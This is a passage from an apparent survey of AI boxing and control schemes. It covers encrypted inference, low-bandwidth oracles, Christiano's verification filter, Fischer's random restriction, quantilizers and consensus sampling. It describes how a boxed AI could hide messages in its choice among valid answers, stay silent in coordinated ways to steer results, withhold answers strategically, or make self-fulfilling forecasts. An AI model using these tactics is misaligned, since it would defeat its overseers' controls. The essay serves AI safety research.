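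Some of this slowdown comes from having to hide which items in memory the program uses. An ordinary program can look up a single item, but a simple encrypted design has to process all of them at every step. This slows neural networks less, because they perform nearly the same calculations whatever the input.

Language models already run under encryption. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds per token, or short piece of text, for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. If the model would produce 100 tokens a second without encryption, that is a slowdown of up to 10,000 times. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system that takes about 366 seconds to process a 128-token input on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware.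 Multi-party computation isn't obviously faster for such models. *FESC* (2026) cites the paper on a system called PUMA, whose title claims secure inference with the similar-sized LLaMA-7B "in five minutes", but the comparison is loose because the systems differ in hardware and date.

These systems are designed to keep a customer's prompt private, which is not enough for a box. Most of them send each encrypted result back to the customer, who decrypts it, chooses the next token and encrypts that. In a box, the laboratory would be decrypting the AI's words one by one before they had passed any test. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by choosing each token under encryption. It runs GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. On one H100 GPU, it takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt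 and then 544 seconds per token, down from 4,715 per token before optimisation. At that rate, a 200-token recipe would take about 31 hours. A strict version of Christiano's box would also encrypt the model's parameters, which would probably make it slower.

Speeds should keep improving. *TurboFHE* (2026), for example, automatically plans how to divide encrypted inference among several graphics processors. Encrypting the training of a leading model is much further off, and a model trained without encryption has many chances to use a side channel before anyone encrypts it. For now, the models that a laboratory can practically run under full encryption are far too weak to need it. Christiano has since written that the cryptography still seems fine to him, but that he no longer endorses the idea or finds it interesting.

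## Limiting how much an answer can carry

Encryption can stop an AI from acting through its hardware, but when several answers would pass the test, the AI still chooses which one people see. That choice can do harm even if every answer is correct.

A mathematical proof shows how much room this leaves. If a proof contains fifty pairs of steps that can each go in either order, it has 2⁵⁰ correct versions, and the AI can encode any 50-bit message by choosing one of them. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano worries that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, could contain an encoded threat. He also imagines a program that correctly predicts how galaxies move but is also a destructive AI.

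The obvious remedy is to allow only a few answers, all of them harmless. Christiano tried a more ambitious approach: allowing long answers without letting the AI choose which one to give.

### A list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the simpler design a low-bandwidth oracle. The AI can only pick from a list of answers written by the operators, who must first be satisfied that none of them could lead to its release. In the most extreme version, the list is just "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit anything shorter.

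Nobody has a good way to estimate K, and it must depend on the question. "Yes" is a harmless reply to most questions, but not to "Is this drug safe for children?" when the drug is unsafe for them. The operators therefore have to vet each answer together with what they would do if they received it. If the list is 20 compounds that have already passed human trials, the worst choice probably gives the laboratory a drug that doesn't work.

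The AI's reward must also be episodic, so that the AI is myopic, meaning it cares only about the current question. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together.

In one of the paper's examples, the list contains companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward for naming company o is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

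where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 20 companies, the best choice earns 1, the fifth-best about 0.79 and the worst 0.

The stock market ranks every company at no cost to the operators. A laboratory would have to test all 20 compounds to work out the same reward, and then it wouldn't need the AI. For such cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing the AI's choice with a random one. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, applies this comparison to a million research projects. The operators fund the AI's choice and a random project for a year, and reward the AI if they judge that its choice did better. But a list of a million projects gives the AI about 20 bits of choice, and nobody could check every project for hidden dangers first.

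People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before the outcome is known, so the answer can affect the outcome. Suppose the AI is asked which share will rise most. Share X would rise by 5 per cent and share Y by 4 per cent if it gave no answer, but buyers push up whichever share it names by another 3 points. Y would then rise more than X if the AI named it, by 7 per cent to 5, so naming either share earns the full reward and the AI is free to choose between them. If being named added only half a point, Y would still finish behind X, and only naming X would earn the full reward.

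Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the AI replies, and they recommend asking only questions of this kind or ones whose outcome the reply can't affect. Questions about chemistry do well by this standard, because announcing that a compound blocks a protein doesn't make it true. The counterfactual oracle, from the same paper, instead earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads.

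### Adding up the bits

Choosing one of 20 options conveys log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A laboratory that asks 100 such questions can receive up to 432 bits. English text carries very roughly 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, so 432 bits is enough for a short paragraph.

It is also enough to design a protein. Living things build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, all of which people eat every day. If a laboratory asked the AI 100 times in a row which amino acid should come next, the AI could choose any of about 10¹³⁰ proteins, and some short proteins are potent venoms. A list containing only safe answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a chain built from them is safe.

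The total also depends on what else the AI controls.

| What the AI can choose | Bits per question | Bits in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 100 |
| One of 20 options | 4.3 | 432 |
| One of 20 options, or no answer | 4.4 | 439 |
| One of 20 options, sent in any minute of an hour | 10.2 | 1,023 |

In the last row, the timing of the answers carries more information than the answers do. A program can easily close this side channel by holding each answer until the hour is up.

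These figures are upper limits. If only one of the 20 options earns the full reward, an AI that wants the reward has to choose it and can't use the question to send anything else. If two options earn the full reward, the AI has one free bit per question, or 100 bits over the series. Even a long answer may leave the AI no choice. If someone asks for the two prime factors of a large number, smaller one first, the reply may have thousands of digits, but the question determines every digit.

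Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against using several oracles to get around a limit on message length. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask a different oracle for each half of the answer. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both collect a much higher reward when the message gets them released. This problem doesn't arise if the operators can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they run the second.

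### A filter that reports only yes or no

Christiano's proposal is for problems whose solutions a program can check, such as finding a proof or a physical theory that fits a body of data. He presents it as a story about a genie who hates humanity and is trapped in a bottle, but the details also apply to a boxed AI.

His first idea is a filter that lets any valid solution through and blocks everything else. He rejects it because the AI would still have far too much choice among valid solutions, as with the proof that contains a threat. A second filter checks the solution but keeps it hidden, and reports only whether the AI submitted a valid one. It accepts submissions for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends, so the AI can't send a signal through the timing.

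The AI can't fake a yes, because the filter gives one only after checking an actual solution. It can produce a no by submitting nothing, so the operators have to give it a reason to look for a solution. Christiano imagines an AI whose goal is to have a reward button pressed before a punishment button. The operators press the reward button for a yes or the punishment button for a no, then destroy the AI in either case and give the next question to a new one.

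Vladimir Nesov, another writer on LessWrong, asked in the comments why anyone would need the filter if the AI already had a good reason to be honest. He suggested that the operators could ask for the shortest proof in plain English. Christiano answered that punishing lies requires detecting them, whereas his operators only need to see whether a valid solution arrived. Another commenter, jimrandomh, added that the checker already guarantees a correct proof, so the main aim was to remove every choice the AI has apart from being correct, rather than to make it honest.

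### Rebuilding a solution from the verdicts

A yes shows only that a solution exists, but a series of verdicts can reveal the solution itself. Suppose a problem has two valid solutions, 101 and 110, and that the AIs would prefer people to see 110. The operators first ask for a solution one bit long, then two, then three, and get no, no and yes. They then ask about the beginning of the solution, one bit at a time:

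- Can you find a solution that begins with 0? No.
- With 1? Yes.
- With 10? Yes.
- With 100? No.
- With 101? Yes.

The result is 101. The AI that received the question about 10 would have preferred to submit 110, but the filter would have rejected that, so the AI could only get a yes by submitting 101. If every AI does its best to earn its reward, the operators always get the shortest solution the AIs can find, or the first in numerical order if several have that length, regardless of what the AIs prefer.

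The solution can still be dangerous. Christiano notes that if almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity, this method would probably find one that did. The method only prevents the AI from seeking out a rare dangerous solution among many safe ones.

The method is also slow. Christiano says it takes two questions per bit, so at ten minutes per question, a proof of 10,000 bits would take about 139 days. A proof a trillion symbols long would take tens of millions of years.

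He therefore suggests a faster version that needs only about 80 questions for the trillion-symbol proof, or a little over 13 hours. The operators find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. They then add random constraints until only one solution is left. If there are N solutions and each constraint rules out half of all candidates, k constraints leave about N/2ᵏ. Finding the right k the same way takes about 40 more questions. The last AI then submits a solution that meets all the constraints, and the filter releases it in full. This should be safe because the AI has only one solution it can submit.

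If the solutions are 101 and 110, one could pick some of the three bit positions at random and require the bits there to add up to an even number. Of the eight ways to pick positions, including picking none, four leave exactly one solution, two leave both and two leave neither. A single attempt therefore often fails, though Christiano says a careful procedure can make the chance of error negligible.

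Another reader, Oscar Cunningham, suggested asking a single AI for a solution and a proof that no shorter one exists. Christiano replied that such proofs are probably far too long for anyone to check, however clever the AI. The operators must therefore infer that no shorter solution exists from the AIs' failures to find one.

### AIs that stay silent

In the 2017 paper, the operators can safely split a question only if they can check each part before moving on. Christiano's method seems to meet this condition because the filter checks every submission, but when the AI answers no, the filter has nothing to check. That answer may mean that no solution exists, that the AI couldn't find one, or that the AI chose not to submit one it found.

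One silent AI is enough to change the result in the example.

| Question | Everyone honest | Third AI stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Begins with 0? No | Begins with 0? No |
| 2 | Begins with 1? Yes | Begins with 1? Yes |
| 3 | Begins with 10? Yes | Begins with 10? No |
| 4 | Begins with 100? No | Begins with 11? Yes |
| 5 | Begins with 101? Yes | Begins with 110? Yes |
| Result | 101 | 110 |

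In the faster version, an AI can achieve more by staying silent once. Suppose a 16-bit problem has 1,024 solutions. The operators start with eight constraints, which should leave about four solutions, but the AI stays silent. They conclude that eight is too many, try four, six and seven, get a yes each time and stop at seven. This leaves about eight solutions instead of one, so the last AI has three bits of free choice over an answer that people will read in full.

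The commenter jsteinhardt explained how the AIs might arrive at the same target. Each could separately decide to aim for something obvious, such as the first proof in alphabetical order that contains a harmful message to humanity, and stay silent whenever a yes would lead elsewhere. Yudkowsky objected more generally that the AIs could coordinate without any contact, because each can work out that the others are in the same position and predict what they will do.

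This is usually called acausal trade, which *Acausal Trade* (2025) defines as two agents benefiting by each predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they can't communicate or affect each other. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies a related idea for agents in parts of the universe that can never interact. If two agents think alike, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will too. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem in which the agents have to settle on a compromise while unsure of each other's values. Boxed AIs with different goals would have the same difficulty, but copies of one model would find it much easier to agree.

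Christiano had considered coordination and believed the incentives he proposed ruled it out. An AI that stays silent when it has a solution gets its worst possible outcome, and no later AI can make up for that. Jimrandomh defended him by pointing out that this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did. An AI that puts its own reward above everything else prefers everyone being honest to everyone staying silent, so the others have nothing to offer it.

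This defence works only if the AIs have very particular goals. Christiano agreed that the AIs could exploit the scheme if they valued a share in a later takeover more than their immediate reward. Jimrandomh himself doubted that the assumption would hold, because an AI that controlled the world might find a way to undo its punishment. The assumption is especially hard to justify for a laboratory that boxes its AI because it can't find out what the AI wants.

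### Wei Dai's refutation

Christiano later added two notes to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. In the first, he accepts that he hasn't shown that a rational AI would try to earn its reward. He compares his argument with Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts a fortune in a closed box only if it expects a person to leave a smaller prize behind. The same reasoning would tell everyone to take both the box and the prize, since the money is already in the box or not, and he doesn't accept that conclusion. He also can't rule out that an AI would hold back because it suspected it was in a simulation and thought the real reward depended on its restraint.

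The second note says that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and credits remarks by Wei Dai and cousin_it, two other writers on the forum.

In the original discussion, Cousin_it described what an AI could work out from inside a sealed box. If it started with a very broad range of hypotheses about the outside world, it could examine its own program, consider which worlds would probably contain it, and conclude that its makers run many boxed AIs. It might then conspire with the other AIs. A reader objected that learning so much from one's own code might take infinite memory and time. That seems right for the more exotic examples, such as finding a helpful AI built by aliens on Alpha Centauri. But the AIs in Christiano's scheme need to infer much less. An AI asked for a solution that begins with 10 can guess from the request alone that somebody has asked about 1.

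Wei Dai's April 2012 comment relies on his post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, which describes two imaginary AIs, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. A powerful being has used the millionth digit of pi to decide which of them controls the universe. The digit is odd, so the paperclip AI controls a universe that could produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staples AI would have controlled one that could produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

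The staples AI now asks the paperclip AI to hand over control. It argues that before they knew the digit, both would have wanted a deal in which the winner gave control to the loser. For the paperclip AI, the deal would have replaced an even chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips with an even chance of 10²⁰. If the paperclip AI accepts this argument, it should hand over control, even though the two never made the deal.

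In his comment, Wei Dai points out that the boxed AIs could reason the same way. Each might commit to cooperating with the others before it has found a proof, while it doesn't yet know whether it will be a "winner" or a "loser". Christiano's argument considers only an AI that already has a solution and can only lose by staying silent. But whether a solution begins with 10 is a mathematical fact, like the digit of pi, and an AI doesn't know before the search whether its solution will.

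The example with 101 and 110 shows that AIs can make such a deal without lowering their chance of reward. In both columns of the table, three of the five AIs earn their reward and two are punished, so an AI that chose its policy before it knew which question it would get would have a three-in-five chance of reward either way. Even if it put its own reward above everything else, as jimrandomh assumed, that would give it no reason to prefer honesty, and it would act on its preference for 110.

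Finding an n-bit solution always produces n yeses once the length is known, plus a no for each 1 in the solution. The AIs as a group therefore lose nothing by steering towards another solution of the same length with the same number of 1s, but they would receive extra punishments if they steered towards a longer one.

This doesn't mean that real AIs would make the deal. Wei Dai presented his puzzle as an open question. One participant in the discussion changed his mind several times, then said he no longer knew the right answer, and Wei Dai replied that he was in a similar state. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) makes the deal look more reasonable by supposing that the AI has to write its decision procedure before it can calculate the digit. The AI would then probably want a procedure that kept to the deal even after seeing a proof that it had won and would have to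 give up control. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which draws on ideas from Christiano, reports an approach that seemed to work on a variant of the puzzle.

But Christiano needed a proof that no rational AI would stay silent, and Wei Dai had described reasoning that might lead one to stay silent. Christiano replied that the scheme didn't work, although he thought his earlier post on encrypted boxes had held up surprisingly well.

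### What is left of the scheme

The refutation concerns only the AIs' reasons for staying silent, so the filter still works. A yes proves that a valid solution exists, whatever the AI wants and however many others it conspires with, but a no from an untrusted AI proves nothing. If a laboratory asks whether a piece of safety software has an input that makes it fail, a yes is worth acting on at once, but a no shouldn't reassure anyone. The filter also still limits each AI to one bit at a fixed time.

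The step-by-step method still works for problems with a single solution, and restricting it to these is one of the remedies jsteinhardt suggested. If 101 were the only solution and the AI asked about 10 stayed silent, the next AI could not submit a valid solution beginning with 11. The operators would know that a solution begins with 1 but get a no for both 10 and 11, so they could tell that something had gone wrong. The AIs could withhold the solution but could not substitute another. With only one solution, however, the operators could let the filter release all of it after one question, because the AI has no choice of answer. For problems with many solutions, choosing one at random is another way to limit the AI's influence.

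Even a low-bandwidth oracle with an episodic reward can have the coordination problem. A commenter on *Contest* describes an oracle that recommends one of several courses of action shortly before somebody builds a hostile AI. If one of the options would stop the hostile AI, the oracle might recommend another, because the hostile AI could take over and give it the maximum reward before the episode ends. The commenter considers this a milder form of a problem that affects oracles with long answers. A short list does limit what the oracle can do, but the oracle needs only a few bits to steer people away from the option that would stop the hostile AI.

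Armstrong recommended resetting or replacing a boxed AI after every answer, but people still have the information they have already read. A laboratory that decides it can tolerate 100 bits on some subject should count every answer towards that total, including answers from different copies, later versions and other companies' models that might reason in the same way. If every question has 20 options, each answer counts for about 4.3 bits, and the laboratory would reach its limit on the 24th question.

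## Choosing at random among acceptable answers

Operators can also choose at random among acceptable answers. In the earlier example of selection, a random accepted answer was dangerous about one time in a million, while an AI searching for a dangerous one almost always found it. Nearly all of the danger therefore came from letting the AI choose.

The difficulty is drawing at random from a set that nobody can list. If the laboratory could write down every molecule that passes its test, it wouldn't need the AI. The AI can find molecules that pass, but the laboratory doesn't want it to choose among them.

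### Fischer's random restriction

Simon Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes making the question harder by adding a random restriction. Fischer writes S for the set of satisficing outputs, which meet a stated standard but need not be the best, and D for the set of dangerous outputs within S. (Earlier sections called these sets A and D∩A.) The operators draw a random restriction that keeps about one in every m possible outputs, and the AI must find an answer that meets both the standard and the restriction. If m is much larger than |D| but smaller than |S|, probably no dangerous output meets the restriction, while some acceptable ones do. A program can check both conditions, so the operators don't have to trust the AI about either.

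To draw the restriction, the operators pick a random hash function, which gives every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1, and keep the outputs numbered 0. The function must come from a "strongly universal" family, in which an output is equally likely to get any number and the numbers of any two outputs are independent. In one simple family, each condition requires randomly picked bits of the output to add up to an even or odd number, with a coin toss deciding which. Christiano's scheme uses similar conditions but always requires an even sum. He also needed his constraints to leave exactly one solution, while Fischer's may leave several. Each condition keeps about half of all outputs, so 55 conditions give m = 2⁵⁵. For 200-bit outputs, choosing 55 conditions takes about 11,000 coin tosses, whereas a separate toss for every possible output would take at least 2²⁰⁰.

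Each dangerous output survives with probability 1/m, so the chance that any survives is at most |D|/m. On average, |S|/m acceptable outputs survive, and Fischer shows that the chance that none survives is below m/|S|.

Suppose there are 2⁶⁰ acceptable outputs, of which 2²⁰, or about a million, are dangerous. With m = 2⁵⁵, about 32 acceptable outputs remain. The chance that any dangerous one remains is at most 2⁻³⁵, or one in 34 billion, and the chance that no acceptable output remains is below one in 32. A truly random pick from S would be dangerous with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so letting the AI choose among the 32 or so that remain raises the risk by at most a factor of 32.

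These counts must include every rewording. If a dangerous recipe has 60 places where either of two words would do, it counts as 2⁶⁰ dangerous outputs, and about 32 of them will survive the restriction. The laboratory must therefore either raise m to allow for rewordings or require a format in which each design can be written in only one way. Chemists have such notations for molecules, but not for the instructions that go with them.

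In a strict format, the AI can't satisfy the restriction by changing words, so it has to search through different designs. If it tested acceptable designs one by one at a million per second, it would need over a thousand years on average to find one that survives the restriction when m = 2⁵⁵. One reader worried that extra constraints might force developers to train a stronger and more dangerous AI. Fischer answers that m can be smaller for an AI of limited ability, because finding a dangerous answer that survives only has to be too hard for that AI, not impossible. This assumes that increasing m doesn't make acceptable answers proportionally harder to find than dangerous ones.

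### Choosing m when nobody knows the sizes

Fischer admits to having no concrete method for choosing m. The argument for optimism is that a plan to take over the world is extremely hard to devise, so D should be many orders of magnitude smaller than S. That would leave a wide range of suitable values for m. The operators might estimate |S| from easier problems with known solutions.

Fischer warns that starting with a huge m and lowering it until the AI answers could be very dangerous, because the AI might withhold an answer it already has until the restriction is loose enough to admit a dangerous one. In the example, a patient AI would wait until m had fallen to about 2²⁰, when one dangerous output survives on average. A reader suggested giving up on any AI that withholds answers, but the operators can't tell whether an AI is withholding an answer or has failed to find one.

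Fischer proposes asking different AIs the same question, comparing the results, and scrapping or retraining any AI caught holding back. To avoid detection, the AIs would all have to predict which questions people could answer with another AI's help. Fischer concedes that they might manage this if they all settled on the same rule for when to stay silent, which is the kind of coordination that made Christiano's scheme fail.

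A fixed lower limit on m seems to be a better safeguard. Suppose the laboratory halves m after every silence but commits in advance to stopping at 2⁴⁵. The chances of a dangerous survivor over all the attempts then add up to less than 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million, however the AI times its silence. The laboratory needs only an upper bound on |D| to set this limit. A wrong guess about |S| may leave it without an answer but doesn't make the answer more dangerous.

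|D| is the harder of the two to estimate. Fischer suggests that operators could learn about it by asking the AI for dangerous outputs and discarding them. If the AI succeeds under a tight restriction, there are probably many such outputs. If it fails, the operators learn little, since an AI that hoped to use one later would pretend that it couldn't find any.

### Plans that are unsafe by omission

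The writer Gwern, commenting on Fischer's post, thinks the scheme addresses the wrong danger. In Gwern's example, people ask an oracle dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer and inspect every version for signs of scheming, but there are none to find. Each plan calls for renting cloud computers, running software that predicts protein structures and storing the results in MongoDB, a common database program, but none mentions setting a password on the databases. Strangers find the databases within hours and copy the backups, which include the oracle itself. By the next day, thousands of people are downloading a version of the oracle without its safety training.

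These plans can be insecure even though no hostile mind chose them. Gwern argues that security takes deliberate work, so a plan that leaves it out is insecure by default. If so, D would be a large part of S, and a random pick among acceptable plans would often be dangerous.

Fischer replies that removing the hostile chooser is still extremely useful, because people then have to defend only against accidents and other humans. In this case, they could keep the oracle's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on a different machine. Gwern answers that people were once expected to keep language models off the internet too, but connected them anyway. Fischer accepts that the method doesn't solve this problem and calls it a last resort for use only if somebody has already built a powerful AI that nobody trusts.

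Fischer is right about what the restriction has to achieve, and Gwern is right that a laboratory needs more. A drug recipe might not mention that an intermediate product explodes when warm. If nobody chose the recipe for that flaw, a competent chemist has a fair chance of spotting it, but only if she checks for it. The remaining danger comes from technology that its users don't understand. Another comment compares this to giving James Watt, the steam-engine pioneer, a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity.

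### Dangers that are not rare

Gwern also argues that even one bit of hostile choice could do great harm. Suppose the AI can choose between MongoDB and PostgreSQL, a rival database program that Gwern considers more secure by default. Both are respectable, so nobody will object if the AI always picks the one more likely to leak. Someone replied in the discussion that the restriction doesn't let the AI set any detail it likes. If two outputs survive, the AI can only choose between two random plans or stay silent, and both plans may use the same database.

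How much this reply helps depends on how common the flaw is and how many outputs survive. The table assumes the survivors are independent random picks from S.

| Share of acceptable plans with the flaw | One random plan | AI chooses between 2 | AI chooses among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.003% |

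With 32 survivors, the AI can control almost any common detail, so Gwern's objection holds for the worked example. The operators' best response is to add such details to the standard, for instance by rejecting every plan that doesn't secure its databases, but they can do this only for flaws they know about.

Another commenter doubts that D is small for ambitious requests such as a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The commenter argues that most such acts involve technology that could easily take over the world. Fischer agrees that the goal must be modest and that most outputs meeting the standard must be safe. If someone asks the AI running a paperclip factory for 10³⁰ paperclips, a random acceptable plan will be a disaster. Random choice is much better suited to a request for a single molecule, but the laboratory would still need to run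 its usual trials because choosing at random doesn't protect against ordinary toxicity.

### Taylor's quantilizer

If m is close to |S|, about one acceptable output remains, so the AI has almost no choice. Fischer points out that this approximates an older design, the quantilizer, with every output equally likely at the start. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI risk.

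A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ that people trust, such as the designs competent chemists would propose, weighted by how likely they are to propose each one. It ranks the options by a score and picks at random from the best fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. For example, a maximiser with the goal of reducing cancer rates might choose to give people some other fatal disease first, because that plan scores highly. Humans almost never propose such a plan, so a quantilizer is unlikely to pick it.

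The bound on harm takes only a few steps to derive. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the harm done by output x, which nobody needs to know, and let Q(x) be the probability that the quantilizer picks x. Outputs in the best fraction have their probability scaled up by 1/q and the rest get zero (an output on the boundary gets whatever is left over). So for every x,

Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q.

Multiplying by c(x) and adding up over all outputs gives

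Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(x)c(x).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the chemists' designs have an expected harm of 10⁻⁶ and q is 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻³. The quantilizer reaches that bound only if all the harm lies in the top-scoring thousandth. If harm is unrelated to the score, the expected harm stays at 10⁻⁶.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same cap on harm. A maximiser has no useful guarantee if it always picks one design that the chemists would propose once in a trillion times. That design could do a million units of harm and still add only 10⁻⁶ to the chemists' average harm. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by the researcher Ryan Carey, notes that systems which maximise a mixture of score and similarity to humans have the same weakness, because they tend to settle on a single action.

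A quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ never raises the log-probability of any output by more than about 10 bits. A limit on KL divergence restricts only the average, so one output in 10,000 could carry 46 bits in the earlier example.

### Who has to run the sampler

A boxed AI with aims of its own can't be trusted to quantilize, because it could send its favourite output and claim to have drawn it at random. The random draws have to come from another source. The laboratory could collect 1,000 designs from chemists, or from a simple model trained only to imitate them, before the boxed AI has any influence on the designs.

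Who ranks the designs matters much less. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that any of the 1,000 is harmful is at most one in a thousand. That bound holds even if the laboratory lets the boxed AI pick its favourite, as long as people use the design exactly as drawn and never read the AI's reasons.

The same reasoning applies to the common practice of keeping the best-scoring of 1,000 answers. With normally distributed scores, the winner is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantilizer with the same cap on harm reaches 3.37. The difference is small, so a laboratory that already keeps the best of n answers from a trusted source has most of what quantilization offers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) suggests also subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike the source's typical answers, because the scorer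 may be accurate only on typical ones. The corrected scores may lead to better choices, but the cap on harm doesn't depend on them.

Quantilization can't give an answer much better than its source. A molecule that no chemist would think of in a million tries will almost certainly not be among 1,000 draws. Fischer's method can reach such a molecule because the AI does the searching, but it has to assume that dangerous outputs are rare in S, while quantilization relies on an assumption about the chemists instead.

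### When the guarantee fails

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one design in a million is harmful, the laboratory would need about three million tests without a failure. The paper also warns that lowering q raises the risk while seeming to improve performance, possibly until a sudden failure.

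Choosing at random is unreliable if the people whose behavior forms the base distribution are trying to raise the score themselves. A reader of Carey's post gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test results. Carey replied that picking a random teacher from above some threshold works well only if the pool contains a limited amount of "counterfeit performance", and that all the teachers might be exploiting the test as much as they can.

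Repeated choices quickly weaken the bound. Suppose a dangerous plan has three steps, and chemists would take each step one time in a hundred, so they would carry out the whole plan about once in a million times. With q = 1/100, a quantilizer that chooses among complete plans would pick this one at most once in 10,000 times, but one that chooses each step separately could take all three with certainty. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a laboratory that asks many connected questions is in a similar position.

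The derivation also assumed that harm is never negative, so the score may overrate an output but never underrate it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. If an output can be either much better or much worse than its score, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee. The chemists' designs could look harmless on average because large hidden benefits among the low-scoring ones offset large hidden harms among the high-scoring ones, and a quantilizer would discard those benefits. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden harms are limited, either imitation or outright maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilization.

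### Tests of quantilization

Carey tested the idea in three simple games, each with a score that only roughly matched what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned, and the maximiser learned to lean and fall over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than maximisers in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's programs only approximated a true quantilizer because they had to learn from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games.

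*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related guarantee for an agent whose reward signal is sometimes false. If the agent picks at random among 1,000 states that all appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, and 10 of them really give nothing, its expected true reward is at least 0.891. An agent that maximises apparent reward might choose one of the 10. The bound is weak when the agent can't stay in a good state and spends most of its time travelling.

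Recent assessments are unenthusiastic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers will lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where it would do no harm. The research organisation Forethought, in a comment exchange on its newsletter, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Both criticisms apply mainly to a general agent that must always behave like a quantilizer. A laboratory with one question can draw its 1,000 designs and rank them without training anything, although the answers will be less inventive.

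### Sampling where several models agree

The closest recent relative of quantilization replaces the trusted base distribution with several models, of which only some need to be safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that s of k models are safe, without anyone knowing which. In each round, a program picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then works out how likely each of the k models was to give that answer, and accepts it with probability

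(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If no answer passes within R rounds, the program gives no answer. An answer that all the models are reasonably likely to give will usually pass. If one hostile model is very likely to write a poisonous recipe that the others would almost never write, the recipe will almost never pass. Nobody has to recognise the poison for this to work, which matters because a hidden message or a planted flaw in software can be provably impossible to detect by reading the output.

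With R rounds, the risk of a dangerous answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, if two of three models are safe, with a risk of one in a million each, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. Each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, or about 3.5 bits in this example, but leaks add up over repeated questions.

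The weakness is that safe models may rarely agree. If each round has an even chance of producing an accepted answer, all ten rounds fail only 0.1 per cent of the time, but if the chance is 1 per cent, they all fail 90 per cent of the time. Raising R to 500 would bring failures below 1 per cent, but the bound on risk would rise to one in 2,000. Kalai and colleagues note that even harmless language models can overlap very little. They tested the method only on artificial distributions and image generation. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) calls the method too fragile for practical use and proposes a variant that identifies which models are unsafe for a given task. This variant also has a proved bound on risk.

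Consensus sampling would also reject a brilliant answer that only one model could have found. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss as unavoidable, since that model could also be the malicious one. The loss is serious for a laboratory that keeps an untrusted AI because no other system can design the molecule. The other models would almost never give the answer the laboratory most wants.

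## Oracles that gain nothing from influencing their readers

Short answers and random choice restrict an AI that may want to influence people. Another approach is to remove its reason to influence them. An oracle can have such a reason even if its makers asked only for accurate predictions, because it can make a prediction come true by influencing the people who read it.

Suppose a central bank asks an oracle for the chance of a run on a commercial bank, and depositors read the forecast. If it is 50 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and a run follows with probability 0.99. Otherwise the chance is 0.3. The operators use the Brier rule, which charges the oracle the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected loss of

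(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A calibrated forecast p matches the true chance, so its expected loss is only p(1 − p). That loss is 0.21 if the oracle announces 0.3 and 0.0099 if it announces 0.99. An oracle that minimises its loss will therefore announce 0.99 and cause the run.

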